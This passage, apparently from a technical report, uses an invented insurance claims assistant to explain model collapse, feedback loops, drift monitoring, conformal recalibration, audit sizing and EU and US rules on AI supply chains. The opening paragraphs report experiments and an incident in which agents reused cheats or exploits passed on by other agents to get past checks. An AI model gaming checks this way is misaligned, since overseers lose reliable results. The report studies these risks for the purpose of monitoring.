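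The behaviour depended heavily on what remained in the agent's input. When agents went on to a new problem in the same conversation, 70% of those that had read an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. In the networks, every agent followed the rule on the second problem. Clearing the context therefore seems to remove most of the effect when the weights are fixed.

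There is less evidence from real use. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes agents that used exploits suggested by other agents on a message board. It cautions that an agent would probably not have found the board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat, so exploits may have spread between agents less than it appears.

The insurer would create similar conditions if it gave the cost model approved estimates as examples. If one of those estimates had passed the check because of a loophole, the model could use the same loophole in later estimates.

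### From shared files to shared training data

According to Vaid, it is an open question whether an accepted cheat that enters a training set causes lasting misbehaviour. Related experiments suggest that filtering the data may not be enough to prevent it. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) describes research on "subliminal learning", in which a model that preferred owls generated data unrelated to owls. A second model trained on that data acquired the same preference, even though the researchers had filtered it. This happened only if both models had started from the same original model. The insurer's two models come from different suppliers, which may protect it from this effect, but successive versions of one model usually share an origin.

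The better-known danger is model collapse, in which models trained on generated data lose quality and variety from one generation to the next. Rare cases disappear first. Suppose 1% of claims involve a damaged sunroof, and a model generates 100 examples to train its successor. There is a 37% chance that none of them includes a damaged sunroof. If the successor learns only from these examples, it never learns that sunroofs can break, and neither do later generations, because each is trained only on the previous model's output. If this cycle continues indefinitely, only one kind of case remains.

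The outcome depends on what happens to the older data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) found that models collapsed when generated data replaced the earlier data, and avoided collapse when developers kept the earlier data and added to it. The simplest version of the problem, estimating a single average, shows why. Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of the random error from one batch of data, and suppose every batch is the same size. With replacement, each generation adds a full new error to the one it inherited, so after $t$ generations the variance is $t\sigma^2$. With accumulation, the newest batch makes up only $1/t$ of the data, so its random error counts only $1/t$ as much:

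$$\mathrm{Var}_t = \sigma^2\left(1 + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{9} + \dots + \frac{1}{t^2}\right) < \frac{\pi^2}{6}\,\sigma^2 \approx 1.64\,\sigma^2$$

After ten generations, the variance is 10 times the original with replacement and 1.55 times with accumulation. But accumulation limits only random errors. If every generation makes the same systematic mistake, keeping all the output preserves that mistake.

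### Two models that learn from each other

Public websites contain text from many models, so a new model may learn from its competitors' output as well as its own. Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2025), in *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?*, model this with a system of linear equations. Reduced to a single number that each of $K$ models has to estimate, it becomes

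$$m_i^{(t+1)} = (1-\alpha)\,h_i + \frac{\alpha}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} m_j^{(t)}$$

Here $m_i^{(t)}$ is model $i$'s estimate after round $t$, $h_i$ is the value in its human data, and $\alpha$ is the share of generated data in its training. All models contribute equally to the generated data.

Suppose two insurers each have human data in which a certain repair costs €1,000 on average. Model A starts with the right value, but Model B starts at €600 because of a fault in its first training. The table shows both models' estimates in euros.

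| Share of generated data | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,000 / 600 | 900 / 900 | 950 / 950 | 975 / 975 |
| 90% | 1,000 / 600 | 820 / 820 | 838 / 838 | 854 / 854 |
| 100% | 1,000 / 600 | 800 / 800 | 800 / 800 | 800 / 800 |

In round 1, B's error spreads to A. Human data then correct both models, at a speed that depends on the share of human data. Without human data, the error stays. From round 1 on, the two models agree exactly, so comparing them no longer reveals the error.

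Models can also benefit from training on each other's output. Vu and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of a small language model, OPT-350m, on two sets of science questions and one of school mathematics. They then retrained the copies for 15 rounds on mixtures of original and generated data. When half the data was generated, models improved on subjects that only another model's original data had covered. In one comparison, a model's error score on another model's subject fell from about 3 to about 2, matching the model first trained on that subject. But the models also became alike on each task, which makes them less useful for checking one another.

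### How much human data is enough

Recent theoretical papers seem to disagree on how much real data is needed to prevent model collapse. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (2026) analyses models that repeatedly estimate a normal distribution from a mixture of real and generated data, with nothing marking which is which. It proves that any fixed share of real data above zero prevents collapse, as does a share that shrinks slowly enough. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) concludes that models need more human data than earlier work implied, and cites evidence that small fixed shares are not enough.

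Part of the disagreement may be about what counts as avoiding collapse. In the equations of Vu and colleagues, reduced to one model and one number, the generated data add a random error with variance

$$v_{t+1} = \alpha^2\,(v_t + s^2), \qquad v_\infty = \frac{\alpha^2}{1-\alpha^2}\,s^2$$

where $s^2$ is the variance from one round of generated data and $v_\infty$ the value that $v_t$ approaches.

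| Share of human data | Variance in the long run |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.33 $s^2$ |
| 10% | 4.3 $s^2$ |
| 1% | 49 $s^2$ |
| 0% | Grows without limit |

With 1% human data, the error stays finite, so a theorist can say that the model doesn't collapse, but the error's standard deviation is still seven times that from a single round, which an operator might well call a collapse. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable* likewise reports that estimates converge more slowly as the share of real data approaches zero, so more real data still help in practice. None of these results gives the insurer a percentage that would be safe for its own models.

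Image generators add further sources of error. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) studies diffusion models, the type that includes Stable Diffusion, when every round of training includes a fixed share of fresh real data. It identifies four sources of error in training and generation, and shows that one of them alone is enough to move the model steadily away from the real data. It also notes that a small share of generated data did significant harm in some earlier experiments, while generated data even helped in others.

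Few experiments have tested image and text models together. *Multi-modal Synthetic Data Training and Model Collapse* (2025) repeatedly fine-tuned an image-captioning model and an image generator in three arrangements, with each model alone on its own output, with new labels for the generated data, or with both models together in one loop. The joint loop most resembles the claims assistant, where one model's descriptions become part of another's training data. Xie and Hu report that in a multimodal setting, collapse was less severe when the models had a larger decoding budget, which let them consider more candidates before producing an output. This fits the explanation based on rare cases, since a model that considers only the likeliest candidates rarely generates anything unusual.

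### When payments follow the estimates

The claims assistant may train on its own output even though its data contain only real claims and real payments. If handlers usually accept the cost model's estimate, most payments copy its estimates. *A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect* (Veprikov, Afanasyev and Khritankov, 2024) describes how such loops arise when people use a system's predictions often and follow them closely. For example, a model that predicts house prices may learn from sales that its own predictions influenced. The EU's AI Act requires providers to limit this risk in high-risk systems that continue to learn.

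Suppose a type of repair costs €1,000 but the cost model estimates €800. Handlers accept the estimate in 80% of claims and correct it to €1,000 in the other 20%, so the average payment is €840. If the insurer trains the next version of the model only on these payments, that version learns to estimate €840.

| Version | Estimate (€) | Average payment (€) | Apparent error (€) | True error (€) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
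| 1 | 800 | 840 | 40 | 200 |
| 2 | 840 | 872 | 32 | 160 |
| 3 | 872 | 898 | 26 | 128 |

This is the earlier recurrence with one model and $\alpha = 0.8$. The model improves slowly, but comparing its estimates with past payments shows only a fifth of its true error. If handlers accepted every estimate, the apparent error would be zero from the start and the model would never improve.

Veprikov and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the measured errors in such a loop shrink towards zero or spread out without limit. They test the theory on two artificial datasets. Errors may shrink because the data have come to match the predictions, rather than because the predictions have improved.

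The insurer can break the loop by having handlers assess a random sample of claims without showing them the estimate. It should also record whether each payment came from an independent assessment or an accepted estimate. It could then test the cost model on the independent assessments alone and give them more weight in training.

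## Watching and recalibrating a system in use

The claims assistant can drift after testing, because winter brings darker photographs, garages raise their prices and suppliers update their models. The insurer will notice the drift only if it keeps suitable records and learns the correct outcome of at least some claims.

### What to record

In systems that combine people, models and automatic controls, each part usually writes its own log. Zuniga, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) point out in *TRACE* that these logs are rarely aligned in time. If the photo model's log and the payment log use different claim numbers, nobody can tell whether the wrong payments began before or after an update. The insurer needs one record for each claim, with a single identifier and a time for each step.

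| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| Version of every component | Photo model 4.1, cost model 7, rules of 3 May |
| Input and output at each handoff | Photographs, description, estimate, checking model's verdict |
| Stated confidence | €1,800 ± €620, at 90% |
| Outcome, its source and its date | €2,050, independent assessor, 9 July |
| Chance that the claim had of being audited | 5% |

Model names alone don't identify a version of a system. Dubey and Huo (2026), in *Certified Adaptive Refresh*, studied a question-answering system in which several retrievers search separate document collections, score possible answers with a shared model and send the scores to a central hub. They count any change to the model, a retriever, the documents, the threshold rule or the way the hub combines scores as a new configuration. By the same logic, changing the claims assistant's prompt or price list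 creates a new configuration.

They also had software compare a digital fingerprint of each retrieval site with the approved one. After unapproved changes, this check cut the share of questions answered with too high a miss rate from 29.8% to 0.4%. The insurer can't fingerprint a closed model that runs on a supplier's computers, but it can send the model the same 50 photographs every night and compare the descriptions.

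### Inputs, answers and traffic

After a hailstorm, an insurer's claims system receives photographs of dented roofs instead of scraped doors. This change in inputs does no harm if the cost model handles hail well. If garages raise their prices by 15%, the photographs look the same but the correct estimates are higher, so the relation between inputs and correct answers has changed. A change can also affect only what the components pass to each other. For example, the photo model might start to write shorter descriptions, after which the checking model refers 7% of claims to handlers instead of 12%. The shorter descriptions are a change in inputs for the cost model, but an insurer that monitored only the photographs would miss it.

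*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses two monitors to distinguish the price rise from the hailstorm. The input monitor tracks only the inputs, while the error monitor measures how far predictions are from the correct answers. When the inputs change, the error monitor gives more weight to past cases that resemble the new ones. If only the input monitor reacts, the change is probably harmless. If only the error monitor reacts, the relation between inputs and correct answers has probably changed. If both react, the new inputs may be too unlike the old ones, although a price rise during a hailstorm would also trigger both monitors.

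The researchers used real datasets but created the changes themselves. On a survey of medical spending, the error monitor detected a changed relation after 116 cases on average, compared with 537 for a method that only counts how often prediction ranges miss. This speed can bring needless alarms. Dubey and Huo tested an older monitor of the same family on changes that altered the scores without causing more misses. It raised an alarm in up to 96.9% of runs, compared with 0.3% for their own monitor, which counts misses.

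Operators can monitor traffic without knowing the correct answers, so a change can show up within a day. *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) combines 12 measures into a stability index for systems of language-model agents. The measures include the number of messages needed to hand over a task, how often agents agree, which tools they use and how often people intervene. The index signals drift when it stays below 0.75 for three consecutive windows of 50 interactions.

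The data in this study are entirely simulated, although parts of the paper read as if Rath had observed deployed agents. In 847 simulated workflows, the success rate was 87.3% for stable systems and 50.6% for drifting ones. The study also reports that drifting systems needed three times as many human interventions, but this is partly true by definition, because interventions lower the index. The list of measures is still useful, but the insurer would have to set thresholds from its own records.

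The TRACE benchmark tests whether software can find where artificially introduced drift began. Zuniga and colleagues took computer-planned demonstrations of household tasks and added one disturbance to each, which gave 1,918 records. For example, they moved an object, made the agent misidentify one, or added a rule that blocked a later action. Each record shows, step by step, the state of the world, the agent's observation and decision, the active rules, and who was in control.

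The best network scored 0.76 at identifying the affected layer, where 1 is perfect and random guessing scores about 0.20. It placed the start of the drift within one step in 58% of cases. In an early test, accuracy at finding the exact step was 98%, because one field in the records revealed the injection. Without that field, accuracy fell to 22%. Zuniga and colleagues acknowledge that real drift is more gradual and mixed than their injected faults, so even the corrected scores may overstate performance in a deployed system.

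### A drift test that allows constant checking

An ordinary significance test assumes that someone looks at the data once. If the insurer ran one every week and acted on the first significant result, it would sooner or later get a false alarm. Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, describe a test that stays valid however often anyone looks. An imaginary gambler bets against the statement that the error rate is at most $\epsilon$. The gambler starts with a wealth of $M_0 = 1$, and after each case

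$$M_t = M_{t-1}\,\big(1 + \lambda_t\,(z_t - \epsilon)\big)$$

Here $z_t$ is 1 if the system was wrong and 0 if it was right. $\lambda_t$ is the size of the bet, which the gambler must choose before seeing the outcome. The alarm goes off when the wealth reaches $1/\delta$, where $\delta$ is the acceptable probability of a false alarm.

Suppose the insurer accepts serious errors in 5% of claims and wants to know if the rate rises to 8%. A serious error is a payment off by more than €500 or a valid claim that the assistant rejects. With a bet of $\lambda = 0.632$, every serious error multiplies the wealth by 1.6 and every other claim multiplies it by 0.968. Two claims without a serious error followed by one with a serious error multiply the wealth by $0.968 \times 0.968 \times 1.6 = 1.50$. With $\delta = 5\%$, the alarm goes off when the wealth reaches 20.

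If the error rate is exactly 5%, the average multiplier is $0.05 \times 1.6 + 0.95 \times 0.968 = 1$, so the game is fair and the gambler's chance of ever turning 1 into 20 is at most one in 20. With a lower error rate, the game is unfavourable to the gambler and the chance is smaller.

The gambler's wealth shrinks while the system works well, so the test is slower to detect a later problem. After 200 claims with a 5% error rate, the wealth is typically about 0.25, and the gambler has to recover that loss before reaching 20. Dubey and Huo reduce this delay by dividing the initial wealth among bets that start at different times.

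### Recalibrating as outcomes arrive

The drift test raises an alarm but leaves the cost model's ranges as they were. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, proposed adjusting the ranges after every outcome. Their method builds on split conformal prediction, which takes the width of a range from a sorted list of past errors, and moves up or down that list according to this rule:

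$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma\,(\alpha - \mathrm{err}_t)$$

The target miss rate is $\alpha$, for example 10%, and $\alpha_t$ is the working level for claim $t$. $\mathrm{err}_t$ is 1 if the final cost fell outside the range and 0 otherwise. A lower working level gives a wider range. The step size $\gamma$ sets how fast the level moves.

The table shows the rule applied to invented claims, using a list of 199 past errors. The step size is 0.05, ten times the value in the paper's experiments, to make the changes easy to see.

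| Claim | Working level | Place in the list | Range (±€) | Actual error (€) | Next level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 180 | 620 | 400 | 0.105 |
| 2 | 0.105 | 179 | 615 | 900 (miss) | 0.060 |
| 3 | 0.060 | 188 | 700 | 750 (miss) | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.015 | 197 | 980 | 300 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.020 | 196 | 940 | 510 | 0.025 |

A miss lowers the level by 0.045 and a hit raises it by 0.005, so nine hits cancel one miss. If claim 4 had also been a miss, the level would have fallen to −0.030. Below zero, the method reports an infinite range, which can't miss, so the level has to rise again. Since the level can never move far outside the interval from 0 to 1, hits and misses must stay close to nine to one in the long run. Gibbs and Candès prove that after $T$ claims

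$$\left|\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{err}_t - \alpha\right| \le \frac{\max\{\alpha_1,\,1-\alpha_1\} + \gamma}{\gamma\,T}$$

This holds for any data, including data that change in unforeseen ways. With the step size in the table, the miss rate after 1,000 claims is within 1.9 percentage points of the target. With the paper's step size of 0.005, the miss rate is only guaranteed to be within 18.1 points of the target, but the ranges vary less from claim to claim.

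Gibbs and Candès tested the method on real stock prices and on county results from the 2020 US presidential election, arranged to resemble the order of reporting on election night. Fixed ranges sometimes fell far short of 90% coverage, as with shares in the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. The adaptive ranges' coverage, averaged over 500 trading days or 300 counties, strayed from 90% by only about as much as would be expected by chance.

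The guarantee covers only the long-run average, not the next claim or a particular type of claim, such as roofs or cars. A method that gave nine of every ten claims an infinite range and the tenth an empty one would also satisfy it. If a storm brings a month of roof claims that fall outside their ranges, the level falls, and the car claims that follow get ranges that are too wide. As with split conformal prediction, the remedy is to calibrate each group separately.

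Recalibration can also hide a failing model. If the cost model gets worse, the ranges widen until they contain 90% of final costs again, and coverage looks normal. Dubey and Huo saw this in their experiments, where a harmful change didn't show in the output of an online conformal method. Timans and colleagues show that an adaptive method of this kind and their own drift test both add up the same quantity, the difference between actual and permitted losses. The adaptive method uses this total to change the ranges, while the test uses it to raise an alarm. Running both therefore makes sense, with the drift test on something that recalibration can't change, such as serious errors in payments.

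### Keeping the guarantee when components change

Dubey and Huo extended this kind of monitoring to a system whose components change. In one experiment, they replaced a 1.5-billion-parameter scoring model with a 0.5-billion-parameter one. The system was meant to leave the correct answer out of its answer set at most 10% of the time. It left the correct answer out 9.9% of the time on average when they recalibrated the new model on fresh questions, and 16.4% when they calibrated it on the old model's scores. The operator has to choose the new version before drawing the calibration cases, because a version chosen for its performance on those cases will look better on them than it really is.

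The risk of a wrong bound on the miss rate also grows with each recalibration. If each of 100 recalibrations has an independent 5% chance of giving a wrong bound, the chance that at least one is wrong is 99.4%. Dubey and Huo therefore divide a total error chance of 5% among all the recalibrations. They also let the gambler's wealth carry over from one version to the next. In a simulation with a new version every 100 questions, carrying the wealth over detected 99.9% of harmful changes, while restarting the test with each version detected at most 4.5%.

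Their main test replayed answers that a real language model had given to exam questions. The alarm went off within 5,000 questions in all 210 runs with a harmful change and in none of the 222 runs with a harmless change or no change. The test used fixed lists of possible answers and did not run on a live service. The claims assistant differs from this test most in how it receives the correct answer, which was always available in the replay.

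### Outcomes that arrive late

The final cost of a repair may arrive weeks after the estimate. El Halabi and Brandt (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback*, analyse the same update rule with a delay of $\tau$ cases:

$$\alpha_{t+\tau} = \alpha_t + \gamma\,(\alpha - \mathrm{err}_t)$$

With a delay of five claims, the level for claim 6 depends on the outcome of claim 1, the level for claim 7 on the outcome of claim 2, and so on. In effect, the method runs as five copies in rotation, each updated on only a fifth of the outcomes. The guarantee weakens in proportion to the delay. With a step size of 0.05 and 10,000 claims, the miss rate is guaranteed to be within 0.19 percentage points of the target if outcomes arrive immediately, but only within 19 points if they arrive 100 claims late.

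The effect of a delay depends on how long a disturbance lasts. El Halabi and Brandt divide the delay $\tau$ by $L$, the time over which past errors remain informative. In the simplest of their simulated processes, the correlation left after the delay is $e^{-\tau/L}$. If $L$ is three weeks for errors after a storm and costs arrive after six weeks, 14% of the correlation is left, so the ranges widen when the storm's effects have mostly passed. The ratio predicted performance well for that process but less well for two others, and all the data were simulated.

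A delay can also make the method overcorrect, because it issues many more ranges before the effect of an adjustment becomes visible. *Online Conformal Prediction Methods for Sequential Loss Minimization* (2026) describes this problem and uses data on consumer complaints in which the answers for one day arrive on different days. It scales the updates so that those from one day's answers add up to a single full step. *Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data* (2026) allows for outcomes that arrive up to $D$ rounds late or not at all. Its guarantees still hold but loosen as $D$ grows.

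The claims that close first are also not typical, because small repairs finish quickly and disputed claims take longer. The first outcomes from any week therefore look better than the week as a whole. Dubey and Huo's guarantee for late answers assumes that the delay does not depend on whether the system was wrong, which is unlikely to be true for an insurer.

### Outcomes that never arrive

If the claims assistant rejects a claim, the insurer may never learn what the repair would have cost or whether it should have paid. Suppose the assistant handles 1,000 claims. It pays 900, with serious errors in 45, and rejects 100, with serious errors in 35. The true rate of serious errors is 8%, but an insurer that learns only from paid claims sees 5%. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) studies a formal version of this problem, in which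 a system receives the correct answer only if that answer is in the set the system chose.

Audits solve this if the insurer selects claims at random before the assistant decides, and an independent assessor then examines every selected claim, including the rejected ones. The assessor can report within days, so audits also shorten the delay. But they cost money, so the insurer has to know how many it needs.

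For a single test at the end of a period, a standard formula gives the number of audits needed to detect a rise from 5% to 8%, with a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the rise:

$$n = \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{0.05 \times 0.95} + 0.842\sqrt{0.08 \times 0.92}}{0.08 - 0.05}\right)^2 \approx 383$$

For the gambler's test, the number follows from how fast the wealth grows. At an error rate of 8%, the logarithm of the wealth rises on average by $0.08 \ln 1.6 + 0.92 \ln 0.968 \approx 0.0081$ per audited claim, and it has to reach $\ln 20 \approx 3.0$.

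| Test | Audited claims needed |
|---|---|
| One test at the end, 80% chance of detection | 383 |
| One test at the end, 90% chance of detection | 555 |
| Gambler's test, average | 371 to 429 |
| Gambler's test, if the rise comes after 200 audits at 5% | About 170 more |

The gambler's test needs about as many audits as the single test and lets the insurer check after every claim. With 2,000 claims a week, the insurer would need about four weeks to detect the rise if it audited 5% of them, and about 20 weeks if it audited 1%.

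A second model can help assessors learn more from each audit. In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) have a second model judge the unaudited cases and use the audited ones to correct its bias. Suppose the second model finds errors in 6% of unaudited claims. On the audited claims, it finds errors in 5%, while the assessors find them in 8%. The second model's rate is three percentage points too low there, so the corrected estimate is 9%.

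The gain was modest in their experiments. They monitored a small model that can read images, but only on text questions, with one checked answer and 15 unchecked ones per time step. The error rate passed the limit at step 280, and the alarm came at about step 500, or 530 with the checked answers alone. With a stronger second model, the alarm came at about step 450. Most of their experiments allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, and allowing a smaller chance would delay the alarm.

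### From alarm to release

The figures in this example are invented. The insurer audits 100 claims a week and runs the gambler's test on the assistant's decisions before any handler corrects them.

| Week | Serious errors in 100 audits | Wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 9 | 1.84 |
| 3 | 8 | 4.14 |
| 4 | 9 | 15.3 |
| 5 | 7 | 20.8 |

The alarm goes off at the end of week 5, and from then on handlers check every estimate above €2,000. The log shows that the photo model's version changed at the start of week 2 and that the checking model's referrals fell from 12% to 7% at the same time. When staff rerun the incorrectly paid claims with descriptions from the old version, most of the errors disappear. Because the supplier has withdrawn that version for new claims, the insurer fine-tunes version 7 of the cost model on the new descriptions to produce version 8.

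Version 8 first has to pass two tests on claims not used in training. In the first, both versions of the cost model process the same 1,000 independently assessed claims. The insurer requires a clear net gain and allows version 8 to spoil at most 2% of the decisions that version 7 got right. Version 8 corrects 45 of version 7's 80 serious errors and spoils 12 of its 920 good decisions (1.3%). The net gain is 33 claims, with a 95% interval of 18 to 48, so version 8 passes this test.

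For the second test, the insurer draws 199 more claims and recalculates the 90% range. The new range is ±€640, within the €700 limit the insurer set beforehand.

Version 8 then handles a random 10% of new claims, and assessors audit 100 of them a week. The gambler starts again with a wealth of 1. If the wealth reaches 20, the insurer withdraws version 8. The insurer releases it fully only once the wealth has fallen to 0.05, because the absence of an alarm could mean that there have been too few audits.

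This works because a second gambler, who bets that the error rate is below 8%, would have a wealth of $1/M_t$. Timans and colleagues describe such a reverse bet for conditions that don't change. If version 8 had a constant error rate of 8% or more, the chance of $M_t$ ever falling to 0.05 would be at most 5%. The trial adds its own 5% risk of a false alarm to that of the original test. To keep the total at 5%, the insurer could have planned for both tests from the start and set each alarm at 40.

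In the first three weeks, the assessors find four, five and three serious errors. The wealth falls to 0.30, then 0.15, then 0.027, and the insurer releases version 8 for all claims. If they had found nine errors in the first week and ten in the second, the wealth would have reached 22.7, and the insurer would have gone back to version 7. Handlers would have had to keep checking the larger estimates, because version 7 still makes too many serious errors with the new photo model's descriptions.

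## Who answers for a system built from several suppliers' models

In the last example, serious errors increased after a supplier changed the photo model and withdrew the old version. The customers' contracts are with the insurer, so the insurer owes them any shortfall, whichever component caused it. Its suppliers' disclosures and contract terms determine whether it could have prevented the errors and whether it can recover the cost.

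Many products involve more firms than this. Suppose a large AI developer trains a general model that reads images and text. A specialist firm fine-tunes it on photographs of damaged cars. A software company combines the fine-tuned model with a cost model, a rule engine and a checking model, and an insurer uses the finished product.

### What each firm can see and change

| Firm | What it sees | What it can change |
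|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training data, weights, its own safety tests | The general model |
| Specialist firm | Its damage photographs and the fine-tuned model's answers | How the model describes damage |
| Software company | The messages between components | Prompts, rules, and the choice and order of components |
| Insurer | Customers' complaints and final repair costs | Which decisions its staff review, and whether to use the product |

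The insurer is the first to learn that a customer was underpaid, but it can't see why. The developer could examine the model's internal states but never hears about the claim. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) argues that this is typical, because each firm sees and controls only the part it manages and none can observe all the components and their interactions. Publishing a model's weights helps only partly, because the prompts, filters and software around the model can remain hidden.

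### Why a safety test of the model may not hold for the system

Neumann and Singh give the example of a company's mental-health chatbot. An employee writes that they feel overwhelmed. A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, and an outside service classifies the case as a crisis. A language model then writes a reply that follows the crisis plan, and the company receives a formal report about a moment of stress. The language model responded sensibly to its input, so testing that model alone would reveal nothing wrong.

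Even a change of format can make a test result irrelevant. Suppose the developer's tests show that its model requests a better photograph in 95% of cases when the first is too dark. The software company needs output that its program can process, so its prompt requires a damage score from 1 to 5 for every part of the car. The form has no "can't tell" option, so the model starts giving scores even when the photograph is too dark to judge. The 95% figure is still correct for the developer's tests, but it no longer describes what happens to customers.

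The model in use may also differ from the one the developer tested. A hosting company may compress it to save money. Fine-tuning can also weaken its safeguards, which Cao and colleagues found can happen even when the training data is harmless.

Testing the finished product would reveal the guessed damage scores, but not that the form caused them. Neumann and Singh therefore want auditors to test models and finished products and also trace how components affect one another. This is hardest for agents that choose their tools while they work, because there is no fixed combination to test. Disclosure is also risky, since publishing a safety prompt can help attackers get around it. The paper relies on examples and a review of existing audits, so it doesn't show how often a model that passes its own tests fails inside a larger system.

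### Who counts as the provider in the EU

The EU's AI Act places most duties for a high-risk system on its provider, which is usually the firm that develops the system and markets it under its own name. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes pricing life and health insurance but not paying claims for damaged cars, so these rules probably would not cover the claims assistant. They would apply to a similar chain of models that read scanned medical records and set health-insurance premiums.

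The European Commission's text of *Article 25* describes three ways in which another firm becomes the provider:

- It puts its own name on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
- It substantially modifies such a system, which remains high-risk.
- It changes the purpose of another system so that the system becomes high-risk.

An insurer that bought a tool for sorting medical letters and began to set premiums with it would become a provider in the third way. The original provider would then lose that status for this system but would have to help the insurer comply. An amendment of July 2026 defines this help as technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. But the original provider does not have to help if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one, which it can do with a sentence in its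 terms of use.

Article 25 also requires the provider and its component suppliers to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs. The amendment added AI models to the list of components. MLex's *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* reported that parliamentary officials had pushed during the negotiations to extend the cooperation duties to providers of general-purpose models. The exemption for suppliers of free, open-source tools does not cover suppliers of general-purpose models, even if the model is open.

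The article doesn't explicitly require suppliers to announce updates. An insurer or software company should therefore require notice in its contract, for example 60 days during which both versions remain available.

Separate duties apply to providers of general-purpose models. The law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) describes a test under which a firm that modifies such a model becomes the provider of a new one if the modification uses at least about a third as much computation as the original training. If the original training used 15 trillion tokens, the threshold would be roughly 5 trillion. Fine-tuning on 10,000 claims of 2,000 tokens each uses 20 million tokens, which is 250,000 times below that threshold. The test is easy to apply, but Cao and colleagues show that a little fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour a great deal.

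### Updates and feedback loops in the AI Act

Before a high-risk system goes on the market, its provider must show that it meets the Act's requirements, a procedure called conformity assessment. Under Article 43, the provider must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification. Recital 128, which explains the rule, gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples of changes that may require a new assessment.

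Under Article 43, when a system continues to learn in use, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented in the first assessment don't count as substantial modifications. Recital 128 describes such learning as automatic adaptation, so this exception may not cover an insurer whose staff fine-tune a model every quarter. But the insurer could probably rely on the Act's general definition of a substantial modification, which also excludes changes planned in the first assessment.

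The same wording causes more trouble in Article 15(4). Providers of systems that "continue to learn" must eliminate or reduce "as far as possible" the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and must take measures against any feedback loops that remain. When payments follow a model's estimates and then become training data, the loop is the same whether software or an employee starts the retraining. A narrow reading of "continue to learn" would exclude retraining started by an employee. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) also identifies legal problems and shortcomings in Article 15.

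Neither article covers what happens when a supplier replaces a model without notice. The system's provider can't have planned the change, but the system may no longer comply.

### What applies in December 2026

Most of these rules don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The table combines the regulation's dates with a summary by the law firm Cooley.

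| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| Duties of general-purpose model providers | 2 August 2025 |
| Telling people that they are dealing with a chatbot | 2 August 2026 |
| Articles 14, 15 and 25 for listed uses, such as pricing health insurance | 2 December 2027, previously 2 August 2026 |
| The same articles for AI safety components in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028, previously 2 August 2027 |

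Article 43, on conformity assessment, is in a part of the Act that the postponement doesn't mention. But the assessment checks a system against the postponed requirements, so in practice it can't be done until those requirements apply.

Systems already in use when the rules begin to apply are exempt until their design changes significantly. An insurer that introduces its pricing system before December 2027 can therefore put off compliance by avoiding significant design changes, which gives it a reason to delay improvements. It isn't clear whether replacing one model in a chain would count as a significant change.

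### Planned updates to medical devices in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already lets manufacturers update medical devices under a plan approved in advance. Congress wrote this arrangement, the predetermined change control plan, into law in December 2022. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device, and the manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new submission. The agency's guidance of December 2024 for devices with AI asks for three parts:

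1. A description of the modifications, such as retraining the model on images from a new type of scanner.
2. A protocol for making them, which covers the collection of data, retraining, tests with pass marks, and the release of the update.
3. An impact assessment, which weighs the benefits and risks of each modification and considers how the modifications affect one another.

The manufacturer must not release an update that fails its test, and a planned change must not alter what the device is for. Changes outside the plan go through the usual process and may need a new submission.

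One device with such a plan is Caption Guidance, which shows the user how to move an ultrasound probe to get a usable picture of the heart. The FDA authorised it in February 2020, before the new law. In its 2021 action plan for AI in medical software, the agency highlighted the manufacturer's use of a change control plan for future modifications.

The EU's exception for planned changes is similar but involves less outside scrutiny. For most listed high-risk uses, including insurance, Article 43 lets providers assess their own systems, so nobody else has to approve the plan.

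The insurer could write a plan of this kind for its cost model even though no law requires one. It could reuse the pass marks that version 8 had to meet before release. Planning for a new photo model is harder, because the insurer doesn't decide when the supplier changes it.

### Should the assembler or the supplier carry more?

There is a good case for placing the duties on the firms that assemble and use the system, because they decide what it is for, how its components fit together and which cases go to a person. The developer of a general model may have thousands of business customers and can't test every product they build. Making one firm responsible also helps that firm's customers, who would otherwise have to find out which of several companies made the mistake.

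Others argue that suppliers must bear more responsibility because only they can see inside their models. The probes that Khanmohammadi and colleagues trained on models' internal states were much better calibrated than the models' stated confidence, but a customer can't build such a probe for a closed model. Suppliers can also prevent some errors more cheaply. Suppose a faulty update would cost each of 20 insurers €10,000, and a test that detects the fault costs €50,000. No single insurer would pay for the test, but if the supplier ran it once, it would save €150,000 overall.

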